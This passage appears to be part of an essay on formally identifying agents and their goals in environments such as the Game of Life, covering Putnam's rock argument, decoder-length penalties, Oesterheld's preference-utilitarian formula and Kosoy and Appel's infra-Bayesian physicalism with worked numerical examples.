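The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose an abstract machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms move and its surroundings affect it. We can call its physical states at the first and third moments "A" and those at the second and fourth "B". With these labels, the rock goes through the same states as the machine. The method works for any finite sequence of states, including the sequence a chess computer goes through during a game.

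David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation would also have behaved correctly in situations that never arose. If White had moved a knight, the chess computer would have responded differently, but Putnam's reading covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial can still meet this requirement for any machine that receives no inputs. He therefore adds that the machine's state must have separate parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, and that the physical parts must affect one another as the machine's rules specify.

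An environment program suits the first requirement well, since an observer can overwrite some cells and rerun the program. Requiring separate parts may be too strict, because a compact program can store several values in the same few cells.

### Charging for the decoder

Another reply to Putnam is to make every candidate pay for its decoder, in the same way that Kosoy makes every goal pay for its length. The net score for a candidate with policy π and goal U would then be

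g(π | U) − K(U) − K(decoder)

where g, as before, measures how few policies do as well. The decoder includes everything an observer needs to find the candidate in the program and read its inputs and outputs.

A glider's boundary takes few bits to specify. In a 1,000-by-1,000 grid that runs for a million ticks, we need about 20 bits for a cell, 20 for a tick and 4 for one of the 16 forms. A short tracking rule then finds the glider at every later tick. A boundary drawn around a new arbitrary subset of a ten-by-ten patch at every tick would take 100,000 bits over 1,000 ticks. The number of bits acts as the prior over boundaries that a fair search needs.

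Counting the bits in the decoder also works against Putnam's reading of the rock. Suppose a move takes 5 bits to specify and a player makes 40 moves in a game. A table that maps the rock's states to those moves then needs 200 bits per game, or 20,000 bits for a hundred games. The chess machine on the Life grid also needs a decoder, but the same one works for every game. If it takes 3,000 bits, that averages only 30 bits per game over a hundred games.

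A more ingenious decoder can't escape the charge completely. The decoder and the rock's history together are enough to produce the moves, so

K(decoder) ≥ K(moves) − K(rock's history) − c

where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. If the rock's history is simple, nearly all the information in the moves has to come from the decoder. If the history is complicated, the decoder still has to turn it into chess.

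But K(moves) may be small even for a very large number of games. A decoder could contain a chess engine, use the rock only as a clock, and work out the moves itself. If the engine takes 5,000 bits, it is shorter than the table once there are more than 25 games, and its length stays the same however many games are added. This is the same interpreter as in the comparison of agents and devices, now hidden in the decoder.

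Whether the rock then counts as a chess player depends on how we calculate g. If all sequences of moves are equally likely in the baseline, g keeps growing with the number of games and eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. If the baseline is a simplicity prior, as Kosoy prefers, g can't be much more than 5,000 bits, because the engine is a policy that does as well. The decoder's penalty then cancels it. Suppose the chess machine plays equally well and also has a g of 5,000 bits, and the goal of winning at chess takes 500 bits to describe. The machine's net score is 5,000 − 500 − 3,000 = 1,500 bits, while the rock's is 5,000 − 500 − 5,000 = −500 bits.

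The charge therefore separates the two in this example, but only because the machine's decoder is shorter than a chess engine. If finding the machine on the grid and reading its moves took 6,000 bits, the real player would score lower than the rock. A person in a detailed simulation of physics would probably need a much longer decoder than a chess machine, but the person's behaviour may also have a much higher g to offset that.

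Penalizing the decoder's running time would help, since a decoder that plays chess must compute far more than one that only reads moves. A more direct check, which follows from Chalmers's reply, is to change the candidate and see whether the decoded moves change. Altering a few glider streams in the chess machine changes its play, but altering the rock doesn't affect the decoded moves as long as the rock still serves as a clock. The bridge transform, a construction for determining which computations a universe runs, also relies on counterfactuals.

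The length of a decoder also depends on the language it is written in. A language with a chess engine built in would make the rock's decoder very short. Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as the reference machine for their measure of an agent's behaviour. Applied to decoders in Life, this approach would make a decoder's length depend on the starting pattern needed to run it. This removes an arbitrary choice, but it's hard to see why the rule of Life should determine which decoders are simple.

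A short decoder shows that a good reading exists, but it can still be hard to find by inspecting the program. If a program runs a simulated person in encrypted form with a 256-bit key, the key adds only 256 bits to the decoder, yet no feasible search would find it.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue from difficulties like these that we can judge whether any system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, which includes the observer's choices of boundary, variables and possible goals. Earlier writers require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these properties depends on the frame.

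Beer's glider illustrates the first two. If the candidate is the glider's 22 cells, an ON cell just outside them is an input. If the candidate also includes the next 24 cells, the same ON cell is part of its internal state, and the rule of Life doesn't favour either boundary. When the glider turns, an observer can attribute the turn to the glider's shape or to the cells it met. Beer stresses that the two determine the result together, since surroundings that only turn a glider in its wedge shape can destroy one in its rocket shape.

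The argument is convincing about boundaries, because every method for drawing one requires the observer to choose something. Biehl needs a distribution over starting grids, Beck and Ramstead need a way to summarize the data, and Lewandowski and colleagues need someone to name the cells. Some frames may still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured from a train into one measured from the platform, so observers in both places can check each other's results. No such conversion is known for agency, so an observer who has scored the 22 cells can't use that score to work out what another observer should find for the 46.

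We could at least rank the frames by the length of their decoders. A decoder that follows a glider needs far fewer bits than one that picks unrelated cells at every tick, so almost any reasonable language would rank those two in the same order. But the decoders for the 22-cell and 46-cell boundaries may differ by only a few bits, and then the choice of language could reverse their order.

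## Scoring every structure in a cellular automaton

An observer who can't decide which boundary is right could score every possible one and add up the results. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) proposes doing this in cellular automata, the family of worlds that includes the Game of Life. Oesterheld wants to give a mathematical statement of preference utilitarianism, the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences.

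### Preferences in a world made of cells

Economists had already formalized utilitarianism. They start with a list of agents, give each one a utility function, and look for the outcome with the highest total. These models place agents outside the physical world, as AIXI does, and take their utility functions as given. Oesterheld objects that in reality physical processes produce an agent's preferences. The economists' models therefore leave open which objects count and what their utility functions are.

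A cellular automaton makes both questions unavoidable because it contains nothing but cells. Oesterheld chooses it mainly for its simplicity, and uses a slightly more general version:

- A cellular system has a countable set of cells, a finite set of cell states, and a function that turns each state of the whole world into the next one.
- A space is any finite set of cells.
- A structure gives a state to every cell in a space.
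- A history h gives the state of the whole world at every time step.

A structure is a snapshot of cells at one tick, whereas Biehl's patterns can extend over many ticks. The 22 cells of a glider form a structure, and so do any 22 unrelated cells. Oesterheld writes str@i for the event that the structure str exists at tick i.

A utility function u assigns a number to an entire history, so a structure can have preferences about any time or place. Identical structures may occupy the same cells at different times, and without the step i they would all have the same utility function. None could then care about its own happiness without also caring about that of every duplicate.

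### A probability for every goal

Oesterheld begins by considering how we might study a very odd organism. We could put it in different situations and see what it brings about. If some quantity goes up every time, and wouldn't have gone up anyway, the organism may want it to increase. Entropy increases almost everywhere, so we wouldn't conclude that the organism wants more of it.

Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

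P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal, for which Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior. The likelihood P(str@i | u) is harder to interpret, because nobody chooses the structures in a deterministic world. Oesterheld treats it as the probability that a hypothetical, approximately rational entity would pick str if it were choosing the structure at step i to maximize u. For each goal, the likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the same space add up to 1, so if many structures serve a goal equally well, each has only a small likelihood. If exactly one goal is correct, P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) · P(u) over all goals.

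The welfare of a structure is its expected utility, and the value of a history is the total over all steps and structures:

W(h) = Σ_i Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h)

This formula doesn't require deciding in advance where agents begin and end, because every finite set of cells contributes at every step. Oesterheld relies on the assumption that meaningless structures get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same value and so express indifference.

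### A switch and a lamp

A simple example is a world with two cells. Cell A keeps its state forever, and cell B copies A's previous state, so A works like a switch and B like a lamp. A starts ON and B starts OFF, so B is ON from tick 1. The two possible goals are "light", which has utility 1 if B is ON at tick 2 and 0 otherwise, and "indifference", which always has utility 0.

All the input probabilities in this example are invented. The prior probability is 1/4 that the chooser wants light and 3/4 that it is indifferent. A chooser who wants light and controls A turns A ON with probability 0.9. B's state at tick 0 doesn't affect tick 2, so a chooser who controls only B picks each state with probability 0.5, as an indifferent chooser always does.

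| Structure at tick 0 | Likelihood under light | Likelihood under indifference | Probability of light | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is ON | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B is OFF | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For A, the weight is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for wanting light and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for indifference, so the probability that A wants light is 0.225/0.6 = 0.375. Since the lamp is ON at tick 2, each structure's welfare equals its probability of wanting light. The two welfare values add up to 0.625. If A had started OFF, the total would have been 0.

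B can't affect the lamp at tick 2, yet the probability that it wants light stays at the prior of 1/4. Bayes' theorem doesn't raise the probability that a useless structure is indifferent, so only the prior can make that probability high. A large world contains an enormous number of useless structures.

The result also depends on the scale of the utility functions. As Oesterheld acknowledges, doubling a utility function doubles its weight in the sum without changing the preferences it represents. If indifference had utility 5 instead of 0, the formula would prefer the dark world, 8.4 to 7.5, because a switch that is OFF is more likely to be indifferent. Oesterheld mentions limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, which would prevent this reversal, but he does not solve the general problem of comparing different individuals' utilities.

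### The missing model of choice

I had to invent the example's figure of 0.9 because Oesterheld doesn't say how the imagined chooser behaves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that he considers no specific models of behaviour, unlike Orseau and colleagues, who use an error rate, or MEG, which uses a rationality parameter β. One could borrow either model. In MEG's model, 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. As β rises from zero to infinity, A's probability of wanting light rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

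But a value for β isn't enough, because the expected utility of a structure depends on what the chooser assumes about the other cells. Oesterheld says that the debate between causal and evidential decision theory makes rational choice hard to formalize, and the lamp illustrates this. Suppose the chooser picks B's state at tick 1 and wants B to be ON at tick 2. A causal chooser considers only the effects of the choice, so it would be indifferent, because B will copy A whatever its own state is. An evidential chooser also considers what the choice indicates. It would pick ON, because in this world B is ON at tick 1 only if A is ON, and then B will be ON at tick 2 as well.

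We also need to specify how an indifferent chooser picks a structure. Take a ten-by-ten patch of the Game of Life in which every cell is OFF. The goal "these cells are all OFF at this tick" might take 60 bits to describe, most of them for the place and time, and a perfectly rational chooser with this goal would certainly pick the empty patch. If an indifferent chooser picks all 2^100 structures with equal probability, and indifference has a prior of 1/2, the odds are 2^(−60) to 2^(−101). The empty patch is then about two trillion times as likely to have this goal as to have no goal. An indifferent chooser that prefers simple structures would avoid this result, for the same reason that Kosoy's simplicity baseline gives little credit to a mouse that always turns left.

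A more basic objection concerns the imagined chooser. Someone who wanted light would set the switch to ON, but this shows only that the switch is useful for getting light, not that it wants light. Oesterheld deliberately treats the two claims as equivalent, following Dennett. Kenton and colleagues also trace a thermostat's goal to its designers, but those designers exist, unlike the imagined chooser. The problem is limited for very simple objects. An indifferent chooser would pick each state of a two-state cell half the time, so the cell's state can at most double the odds of a goal relative to indifference. The problem is much greater for complicated tools. A detailed map would be an excellent choice for someone who wanted travellers to arrive, so the formula could attribute to the map a strong preference for their arrival.

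### Counting the same agent many times

The pair of A and B is also a structure in the two-cell world. A chooser who wants light picks "A ON, B OFF" with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and an indifferent chooser picks it with probability 0.25. The pair's probability of wanting light is therefore 0.375, the same as A's. The formula adds another 0.375 of welfare for the pair, although B adds nothing.

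Each extra cell makes this worse. With ten useless cells besides A, the 1,024 sets of cells that include A contribute 384 in total. The other 1,024 sets, including the empty set, contribute 256 from the prior alone.

Tomasik (2015) discusses the same difficulty for minds in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*. He notes that if his body counts as a system, so does his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead. A system might even consist of half his brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. With about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, there are about 2^(10^80) such systems.

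Counting agents more than once can change which history is best, because the number of times each agent is counted depends on how it is built. It would make no difference if every agent were counted equally often. Suppose one agent is a pattern of 22 cells whose goal can be identified only from sets that include all 22, while another is a pattern of 22 cells whose goal can be identified from any set that includes at least 11. About one set in four million includes all of the first pattern, but more than half of all sets include enough of the second. The second agent's goal would get over two million times as much weight, even if both agents wanted their goals equally.

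*Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* (2021) describes a case with far less overlap, in which Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines but Manuel will later split into two people. On one theory of personal identity, both of those people already share his body, so a painkiller would help two people if he took it and only one if Jimena did. Intuitively, this is no reason to give it to Manuel. The objection to counting overlapping people separately seems even stronger when applied to millions of overlapping structures.

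Tomasik considers counting only connected systems, but this still includes the body with its patch of air. A more promising repair is to describe the kind of processing that a mental state involves and count only the smallest systems that carry it out. This excludes the extra air, but there may be a vast number of kinds of processing to describe. For now, he picks out the most salient systems at each level of organization, such as individual people and any collective mind they form. Each of these repairs needs a rule for drawing boundaries, which summing over all structures was supposed to make unnecessary.

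### Infinite totals and practical limits

In a world that runs forever, the sum has infinitely many terms, so it can diverge or depend on the order in which one adds them. Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term instead of by their totals. If two endless histories differ only by an extra 0.5 at one tick, both totals may be infinite, but the differences between their terms add up to 0.5. When this comparison gives no answer, he is willing to call the histories incomparable or about equally good.

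Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody can apply the formula directly, even to a simulated automaton, because the simplicity prior and the sums over all structures and goals make it incomputable. Applying it to the real world would also require complete information about every particle and a translation into actual physics. He worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and says this is hard to check because the formula is incomputable. The empty patch suggests that the worry is justified, at least when the indifferent chooser picks evenly. Oesterheld accepts that further work might lead to revising or discarding the formula.

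A later paper, Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), aims to measure welfare by whether agents believe that their preferences are satisfied. It replaces the true utility u(h) with the utility that one would expect after examining the agent's physical state. This expectation can differ from the agent's own, because a brain contains information that its owner doesn't use properly. For example, the accident statistics that Bob knows imply a 0.01% chance that he will die in a car crash next year, but he overrates his driving and puts the chance at 0.0001%. Oesterheld suggests ignoring most of the physical detail and looking at the algorithm that an organism runs, though he notes that it is difficult to say which computation a physical system performs.

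### Ku's decision algorithms for brains

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project takes this approach to human brains. It aims to give an AI system a goal based on what people value. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. To find people's values, the program first attributes a decision algorithm to each brain, which describes it in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states.

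The program needs a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating its state must give the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists further criteria for choosing among algorithms. The best algorithm compresses the description of how the brain's states change, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible.

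The translation requirement resembles Biehl and Virgo's consistency test, but the other criteria can rank the interpretations that pass it. For example, an interpretation in which a brain merely tracks a copy of itself doesn't shorten the description, because the copy takes as many bits to describe as the brain. Ku also considers responses to all possible inputs, which excludes interpretations like Putnam's that fit only what happened. The preference for rational interpretations is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.

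Ku wrote the theory as a program, in a language based on set theory, so its attribution procedure is much more specific than Oesterheld's likelihood. The only incomputable part Ku knows of is description length, which a finite approximation could replace. The program would still take absurdly long to run, and Ku found it hard to test because it was written for an infinitely powerful computer.

The two proposals differ most in their inputs. Oesterheld's formula takes only the world, while Ku's program also takes the brains as a separate input. Ku's program therefore never has to find the brains, and nothing leads it to count a brain again together with the surrounding air. Someone with an unlabelled environment program would have to locate the brains before using Ku's method.

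The proposals also differ on what a goal can be about. In a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a reader objected, much as Dennett does, that a thermostat's mechanism alone doesn't reveal its goal. Ku replied that the simplest systems have goals only about their own sensory states, and that a system can have goals about external things if it reasons about what causes those states. Oesterheld's utility functions concern the whole history, so even a thermostat can have a goal about the room. If the imagined chooser wants a warm room and knows what the rest of the grid contains, they will not pick a thermostat that switches on in the cold unless its wire leads to a heater.

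## Asking which computations a universe runs

Oesterheld's formula searches sets of cells for agents, so it counts the same agent many times. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel from late 2021, searches for running programs instead. Given a hypothesis about a universe, it determines which programs that universe runs, and on which inputs. A program has the same inputs and outputs wherever it runs, so nobody has to specify which cells or atoms run it.

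The theory doesn't count copies of a program either. It considers only whether a universe runs the program on a given input. In a podcast interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that it's hard to say when two copies become one. Two servers in separate rooms seem to hold two copies, but we could move them into the same room, or replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

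### The cost of a bridge rule

AIXI's hypotheses need a bridge rule to connect the world to AIXI's percepts. For an AI with a camera, the rule has to specify where the camera is and how the fields and particles around it determine each pixel. Physicists look for simple laws, but the bridge rule is extremely complicated, and Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits to specify than the laws do.

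Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits can matter because complexity can hurt practical learning methods much more than it hurts Solomonoff's mixture. For the mixture, a 1,000-bit rule adds at most 1,000 bits to the total prediction loss over all time, and a camera supplies far more data than that in a second. By contrast, an agent rewarded only for entering the right 20-bit password may need about a million attempts. A few wrong predictions can also do serious harm if they come at a bad moment.

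In Kosoy's example of a bad moment, a towel lands on the camera and turns every pixel black. An AI might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, when the strength of electromagnetism changes. If this exception takes 20 extra bits to state in terms of pixels, AIXI gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of normal physics, and no observation before the first towel can reduce that. A physicist would give it far less weight, because "this camera's pixels are black" takes a very long description in terms of particles, and nothing in physics singles out this camera.

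Bridge rules also make some simulation hypotheses look too plausible, a problem Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose the inhabitants of another universe simulate an AI and write its camera data somewhere that is easy to describe in their physics. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, the AI will favour the simulation hypothesis by 2^100 to 1, other things being equal. The simulators can then control what the AI expects, and may trick it into doing something irreversible before one of their predictions fails.

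### Uncertainty about what a program outputs

A physicalist hypothesis, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, describes a universe from nobody's point of view. An agent considering such a hypothesis looks for places where the universe runs the agent's own source code, and the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. This replaces the bridge rule, but it requires a test of whether a universe runs a given program.

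Their test asks what would be different if the program had returned another output. The output is a mathematical fact, so the question makes sense only to someone who treats that fact as open. Kosoy and Appel therefore start with a finite list of programs and define a computational universe as an assignment of an output to every program on the list. Two programs that each return 0 or 1 give four computational universes, and at most one of them is correct. (A program that never halts gets an output too, but nothing that happens could ever contradict it.)

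The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory represents uncertainty about these outputs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across that set.

Kosoy and Filan discuss a stream of daily bits that shows how a single distribution can fail. Suppose the bits on even days are always 0, and those on odd days are 1 a third of the time. One hypothesis predicts the even days perfectly but treats the odd days as fair coin flips. Another gets the odd days right but gives a 1 on even days a 2% chance. After a thousand days of each kind, Bayes' rule typically favours the second hypothesis by more than 10^15 to 1. The learner ends up wrong about the even days because the hypothesis that predicted them perfectly did poorly on the odd ones. A set of distributions can avoid this by including every distribution in which the even bits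 are 0, whatever the odd bits are.

The same method works for programs. Someone who hasn't calculated a program's output can put "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and every mixture of the two into the set, without having to say how likely either answer is.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about physics and computations and adds a third item, the set α of computational universes consistent with the physical state. If a program has the same output in every universe in α, the physical state determines that output, and the program is running. Kosoy and Appel call such a program realized.

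*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with the calculation 7 × 9. Suppose α contains one universe in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42. Then nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If every universe in α gives 63, the calculation is running somewhere.

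The exact definition uses these objects:

- Γ is the set of computational universes y, and Φ is the set of physical states x. A physical state may describe a whole history, and each hypothesis may have its own Φ.
- A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1.
- A hypothesis Θ is a closed set of contributions on pairs (y, x). It includes every mixture of its members and every contribution that one can get by lowering a member's weights.

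The bridge transform Br(Θ) is a set of contributions on triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to it if it meets two conditions. First, θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α, since the true outputs can't be among those that physics rules out. Second, for every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution

θ_s(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ in α

belongs to Θ.

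The function s changes the programs' outputs but not the physical state. If the changed outputs are outside α, the sum omits their weight, so the total may fall below 1. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains. A program can therefore count as not running under a contribution only if the hypothesis allows the same physical state with a different output.

### One program and a light bulb

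Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and one bulb, which is red or green. The bulb is red with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1. Nobody has worked out the output, so the hypothesis includes both answers and their mixtures.

When the output is 0, some of the weight could belong to α = {0, 1}, which means the program isn't running. Changing the output to 1 would move this weight to cases with output 1 and the same colour. The hypothesis allows red at most 0.2 there, so at most 0.2 of the red weight can belong to α = {0, 1}. It allows green up to 0.8, but there is only 0.1 of green weight to move. Therefore, at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of the weight can belong to a program that isn't running.

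| Output | Bulb | Probability | Most that can be unrealized | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | red | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | green | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Kosoy and Appel prove that, with one program and two outputs, this limit equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7.

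A simple machine would produce exactly these numbers. With probability 0.7 it runs the program and shows red for 0 and green for 1. Otherwise it ignores the program and shows red two times in three. If the machine always ran the program and showed the wrong colour only once in a billion, the distance would be almost 1, and the chance that the program was unrealized would be at most two in a billion. Biehl and Virgo's consistency test did not tolerate such faults.

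The test also gives a sensible answer about Putnam's rock, because a different move from a chess program would not change the rock.

### Why one distribution isn't enough

With a single probability distribution, the transform counts nearly everything as running. Suppose an observer has calculated that the program outputs 0, so the hypothesis gives no weight to an output of 1. The transform can treat the program as not running only if the hypothesis also allows an output of 1. The program therefore counts as running even if the bulb has no connection to it. Kosoy's example is asking whether the universe runs 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

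Giving each output a probability of one half doesn't help much. If the program weren't running for some of the weight on output 1, we could move that weight to output 0. The total for output 0 would then exceed one half, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. So no contribution that uses the full probability can leave the program unrealized. The larger set in the bulb example avoids this because it also contains the distribution that makes output 0 certain.

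### Why the transform never rules a program out

The transform gives only an upper limit on the chance that a program isn't running. A contribution in which the program always runs also meets both conditions, because any change of output then falls outside α and drops out of the sum. In the bulb example, the probability that the program is running may therefore be anything from 0.7 to 1.

This one-sidedness is justified because a more detailed description of the world may reveal computations that a rough one misses. Suppose a machine runs the program and flips a coin. On heads its bulb shows red for 0 and green for 1, and on tails the colours are reversed. If the hypothesis describes only the bulb, red and green are equally likely whatever the output, so the program may be unrealized with probability 1. If the hypothesis also describes the coin, the coin and colour together reveal the output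 and the program is certainly running, so it would have been wrong to rule the program out from the bulb alone.

Kosoy and Appel prove that refining a hypothesis in this way can remove possibilities from the result but never add them. Once the transform shows that a program is running, further refinement cannot overturn that conclusion.

### From a running program to a scored agent

We can treat a program G as an agent only if it takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that G will see a red room, we compare the case where G raises its left hand on seeing a red room with the case where it raises its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that G will see a red room.

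G's choices can affect how many and which programs run. Kosoy and Appel give it a loss function L, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. L depends on which programs run and what they output. For each policy π that G might have followed, they calculate

Loss(π) = the highest expected L over the contributions in Br that are consistent with G following π

Here Br is the transform of a whole prior ζ. Since each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, they transform the hypotheses one at a time, drop the physical states and average the results. The physicalist intelligence of G is then

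g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log₂ Pr[ Loss(π) ≤ Loss(G*) ]

where π is drawn at random from a baseline ξ, and G* is the policy that G really computes. As in Kosoy's measure for agents with a known interface, a high g means that few policies do as well.

Suppose a coin decides whether G sees a red or a green light, and G then presses one of two buttons. A machine runs some other program P only if G presses the button that matches the light, and L is 0 if P runs and 1 if it doesn't. There are four deterministic policies, and only one always picks the matching button. If the baseline weights the four equally and G follows the best one, g is 2 bits. If the light is instead always red, the universe never runs G on the green input, so two of the four policies tie for best and g falls to 1 bit.

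"Consistent with G following π" must be defined carefully, because someone might run G with false memories. If G were responsible for its output in every such simulation, it could never rely on its memory, and Kosoy and Appel say it could then never learn anything. They require G's output to match π on a history only if the universe also ran G at every earlier step of that history. A night's sleep doesn't interrupt this sequence, since G's record of actions and observations continues where it stopped.

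Someone looking for agents in an environment program could first find the programs it runs, then keep those of the right form and compute g for each under different goals and beliefs, subtracting the description length of the goal and beliefs as Kosoy's earlier measure does. Kosoy notes that the scoring procedure needs the candidate's source code, but the candidate itself doesn't. Kosoy intends this for PreDCA, a protocol in which an AI would identify the people whose actions could have prevented its existence and then serve their goals.

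The observer must still draw part of the boundary between agent and world. If G is running, so is a program that computes G's action and returns the opposite one, because that program's output depends on G's. So are programs that return only part of G's action or add something trivial to it. The observer no longer counts an agent again for each useless cell, but has to decide which of these programs describe the same agent and what counts as one of its actions.

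### Thoughts on an external computer

Two programs that always give the same output are also hard to tell apart. If an observer knows that a table of chess replies gives the same move as a chess engine in every position, then under the theory either both are running or neither is. So far, the theory is no better than the tests based on behaviour at distinguishing the table from the engine.

Kosoy later added a requirement that may help, which is that the universe must really run the calculations recorded in the agent's history. In this theory, an agent can run calculations on an external computer before it acts, and its history records these calculations and their results. Formally, every computational universe in α must be consistent with the results in that history.

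Suppose a chess player's history includes the result of evaluating a position three moves ahead. The player passes the test if a different result would have changed the physical world. The table gives the same final move, but nothing in it has to depend on that evaluation. Kosoy writes that the agent's policy then reflects something like its conscious thoughts, so g no longer measures only behaviour.

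She also points out that the requirement may be too weak, because it doesn't establish that the calculation caused the agent's observation. The universe could run the evaluation on a machine the player has never been near, while the player gets the right answer by luck. To apply the requirement to a person, someone would still have to decide which parts of the brain are the agent and which are its computer.

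### Where the link between programs and physics comes from

The bulb example began with the probabilities of red and green for each output. Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify links like these, and whether someone has to say which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a simplicity prior over all possible links and narrows it with evidence. For example, if a computer's screen keeps showing the right results, hypotheses that connect the screen to those calculations do better than ones that don't.

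This makes sense for an agent learning about its own world, but it is less helpful to someone who already has an environment program and wants to know what is in it. To find the chess program on Dennett's Life grid, an observer needs a hypothesis under which the glider streams would have been different if the program had chosen another move. The observer must first discover that connection, much as they earlier had to find a short decoder.

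Knowing too much causes the opposite problem. An observer who had worked out the entire run would know all the chess program's moves. The transform would count those calculations as running whether or not the grid contained a chess player, as with 2 + 2. More generally, any mathematical fact that a hypothesis asserts counts as physically settled, so the result seems to depend on what the observer knows.

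Kosoy and Appel suggest a partial answer to this problem. When an agent inside the universe learns a fact, the universe then contains a physical record of that fact, and other agents should agree that the record exists. They hope for a theorem under which agents in the same universe come to agree on which computations are running. But this answer doesn't cover a researcher who studies a simulated world from outside, because the simulation contains no record of what the researcher knows. The researcher would have to deliberately leave the chess program's moves open, and the theory doesn't specify which other facts to leave open.

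The calculation would also be enormous. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 computational universes and about 10^308 possible sets α. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation needed to find a good policy depends on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the general question is open.

### Caring about programs instead of things

A physicalist agent's loss function depends on programs, not physical objects, so an agent that wants something in the world has to want certain programs to run. Kosoy and Appel apply this to an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. They take the calculations that give a cell's later state from the cells around it, and check which of them the universe runs. A region of a Life history counts as real if it contains everything in the past that affects its cells and the universe runs all the calculations that link those cells.

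It doesn't matter whether the cells are on a computer screen, on squared paper or in the basic physics of the universe. Kosoy accepts the consequence that a physicalist agent can't prefer a real chair to a perfect simulation of one, or a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one. Some people will see this as a reason to reject the theory, because they care which of these worlds they live in.

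A large benefit is that, unlike in Kosoy's earlier measure, an agent can care about things it never observes, such as a stranger's suffering, and all agents' goals concern the same set of programs. As Ogren points out, this makes it trivial to define what it means for two agents to have the same goal.

### Monotonicity

The most serious objection arises because the transform never rules a program out. A physicalist agent prepares for the worst case. If it wants some program not to run, the worst case is always that the program is running, whatever the agent does.

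The bulb example shows the asymmetry. An agent that loses 1 if the program doesn't run has a highest expected loss of 0.3, which it could reduce by building a more reliable machine. An agent that loses 1 if the program does run has a highest expected loss of 1, and smashing the machine doesn't reduce it.

Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction the monotonicity principle. If we hold the outputs fixed, running more programs can never increase the loss. They prove that a loss function that breaks this rule has the same expected values as one that obeys it, so choosing a different loss function doesn't avoid the restriction. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it sees a red room and whether it sees a green room, and the green room is a torture chamber. The principle still requires that seeing both rooms be at least as good as seeing either one, and that seeing neither be the worst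 outcome.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never harm it. In Kosoy and Appel's version, such an agent is exactly as well off as its best-off copy. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing is worse than the end of the universe. Most people disagree, since they can imagine worlds with so much suffering that it would be better if those worlds didn't exist.

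This affects the search for agents as well as their design. A vet who puts a dying animal down wants its pain to stop, but no monotone loss function can express that goal. An observer who scored the vet with g would have to explain the act by some other goal, such as bringing about the owner's relief, and might conclude that the vet doesn't mind animals suffering.

One of several replies from Kosoy and Appel is that people may not be perfect physicalists. Humanity took centuries to stop thinking of its own minds as special, and natural selection did not require people to see them as ordinary. This is plausible, but it means the theory describes the wrong kind of agent for anyone looking for people. Kosoy has since sketched a variant in which each hypothesis also specifies one person's history, and a loss function that depends on that history can take any form. The variant needs a bridge rule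 for that person, so it brings back part of the problem the theory was meant to avoid.

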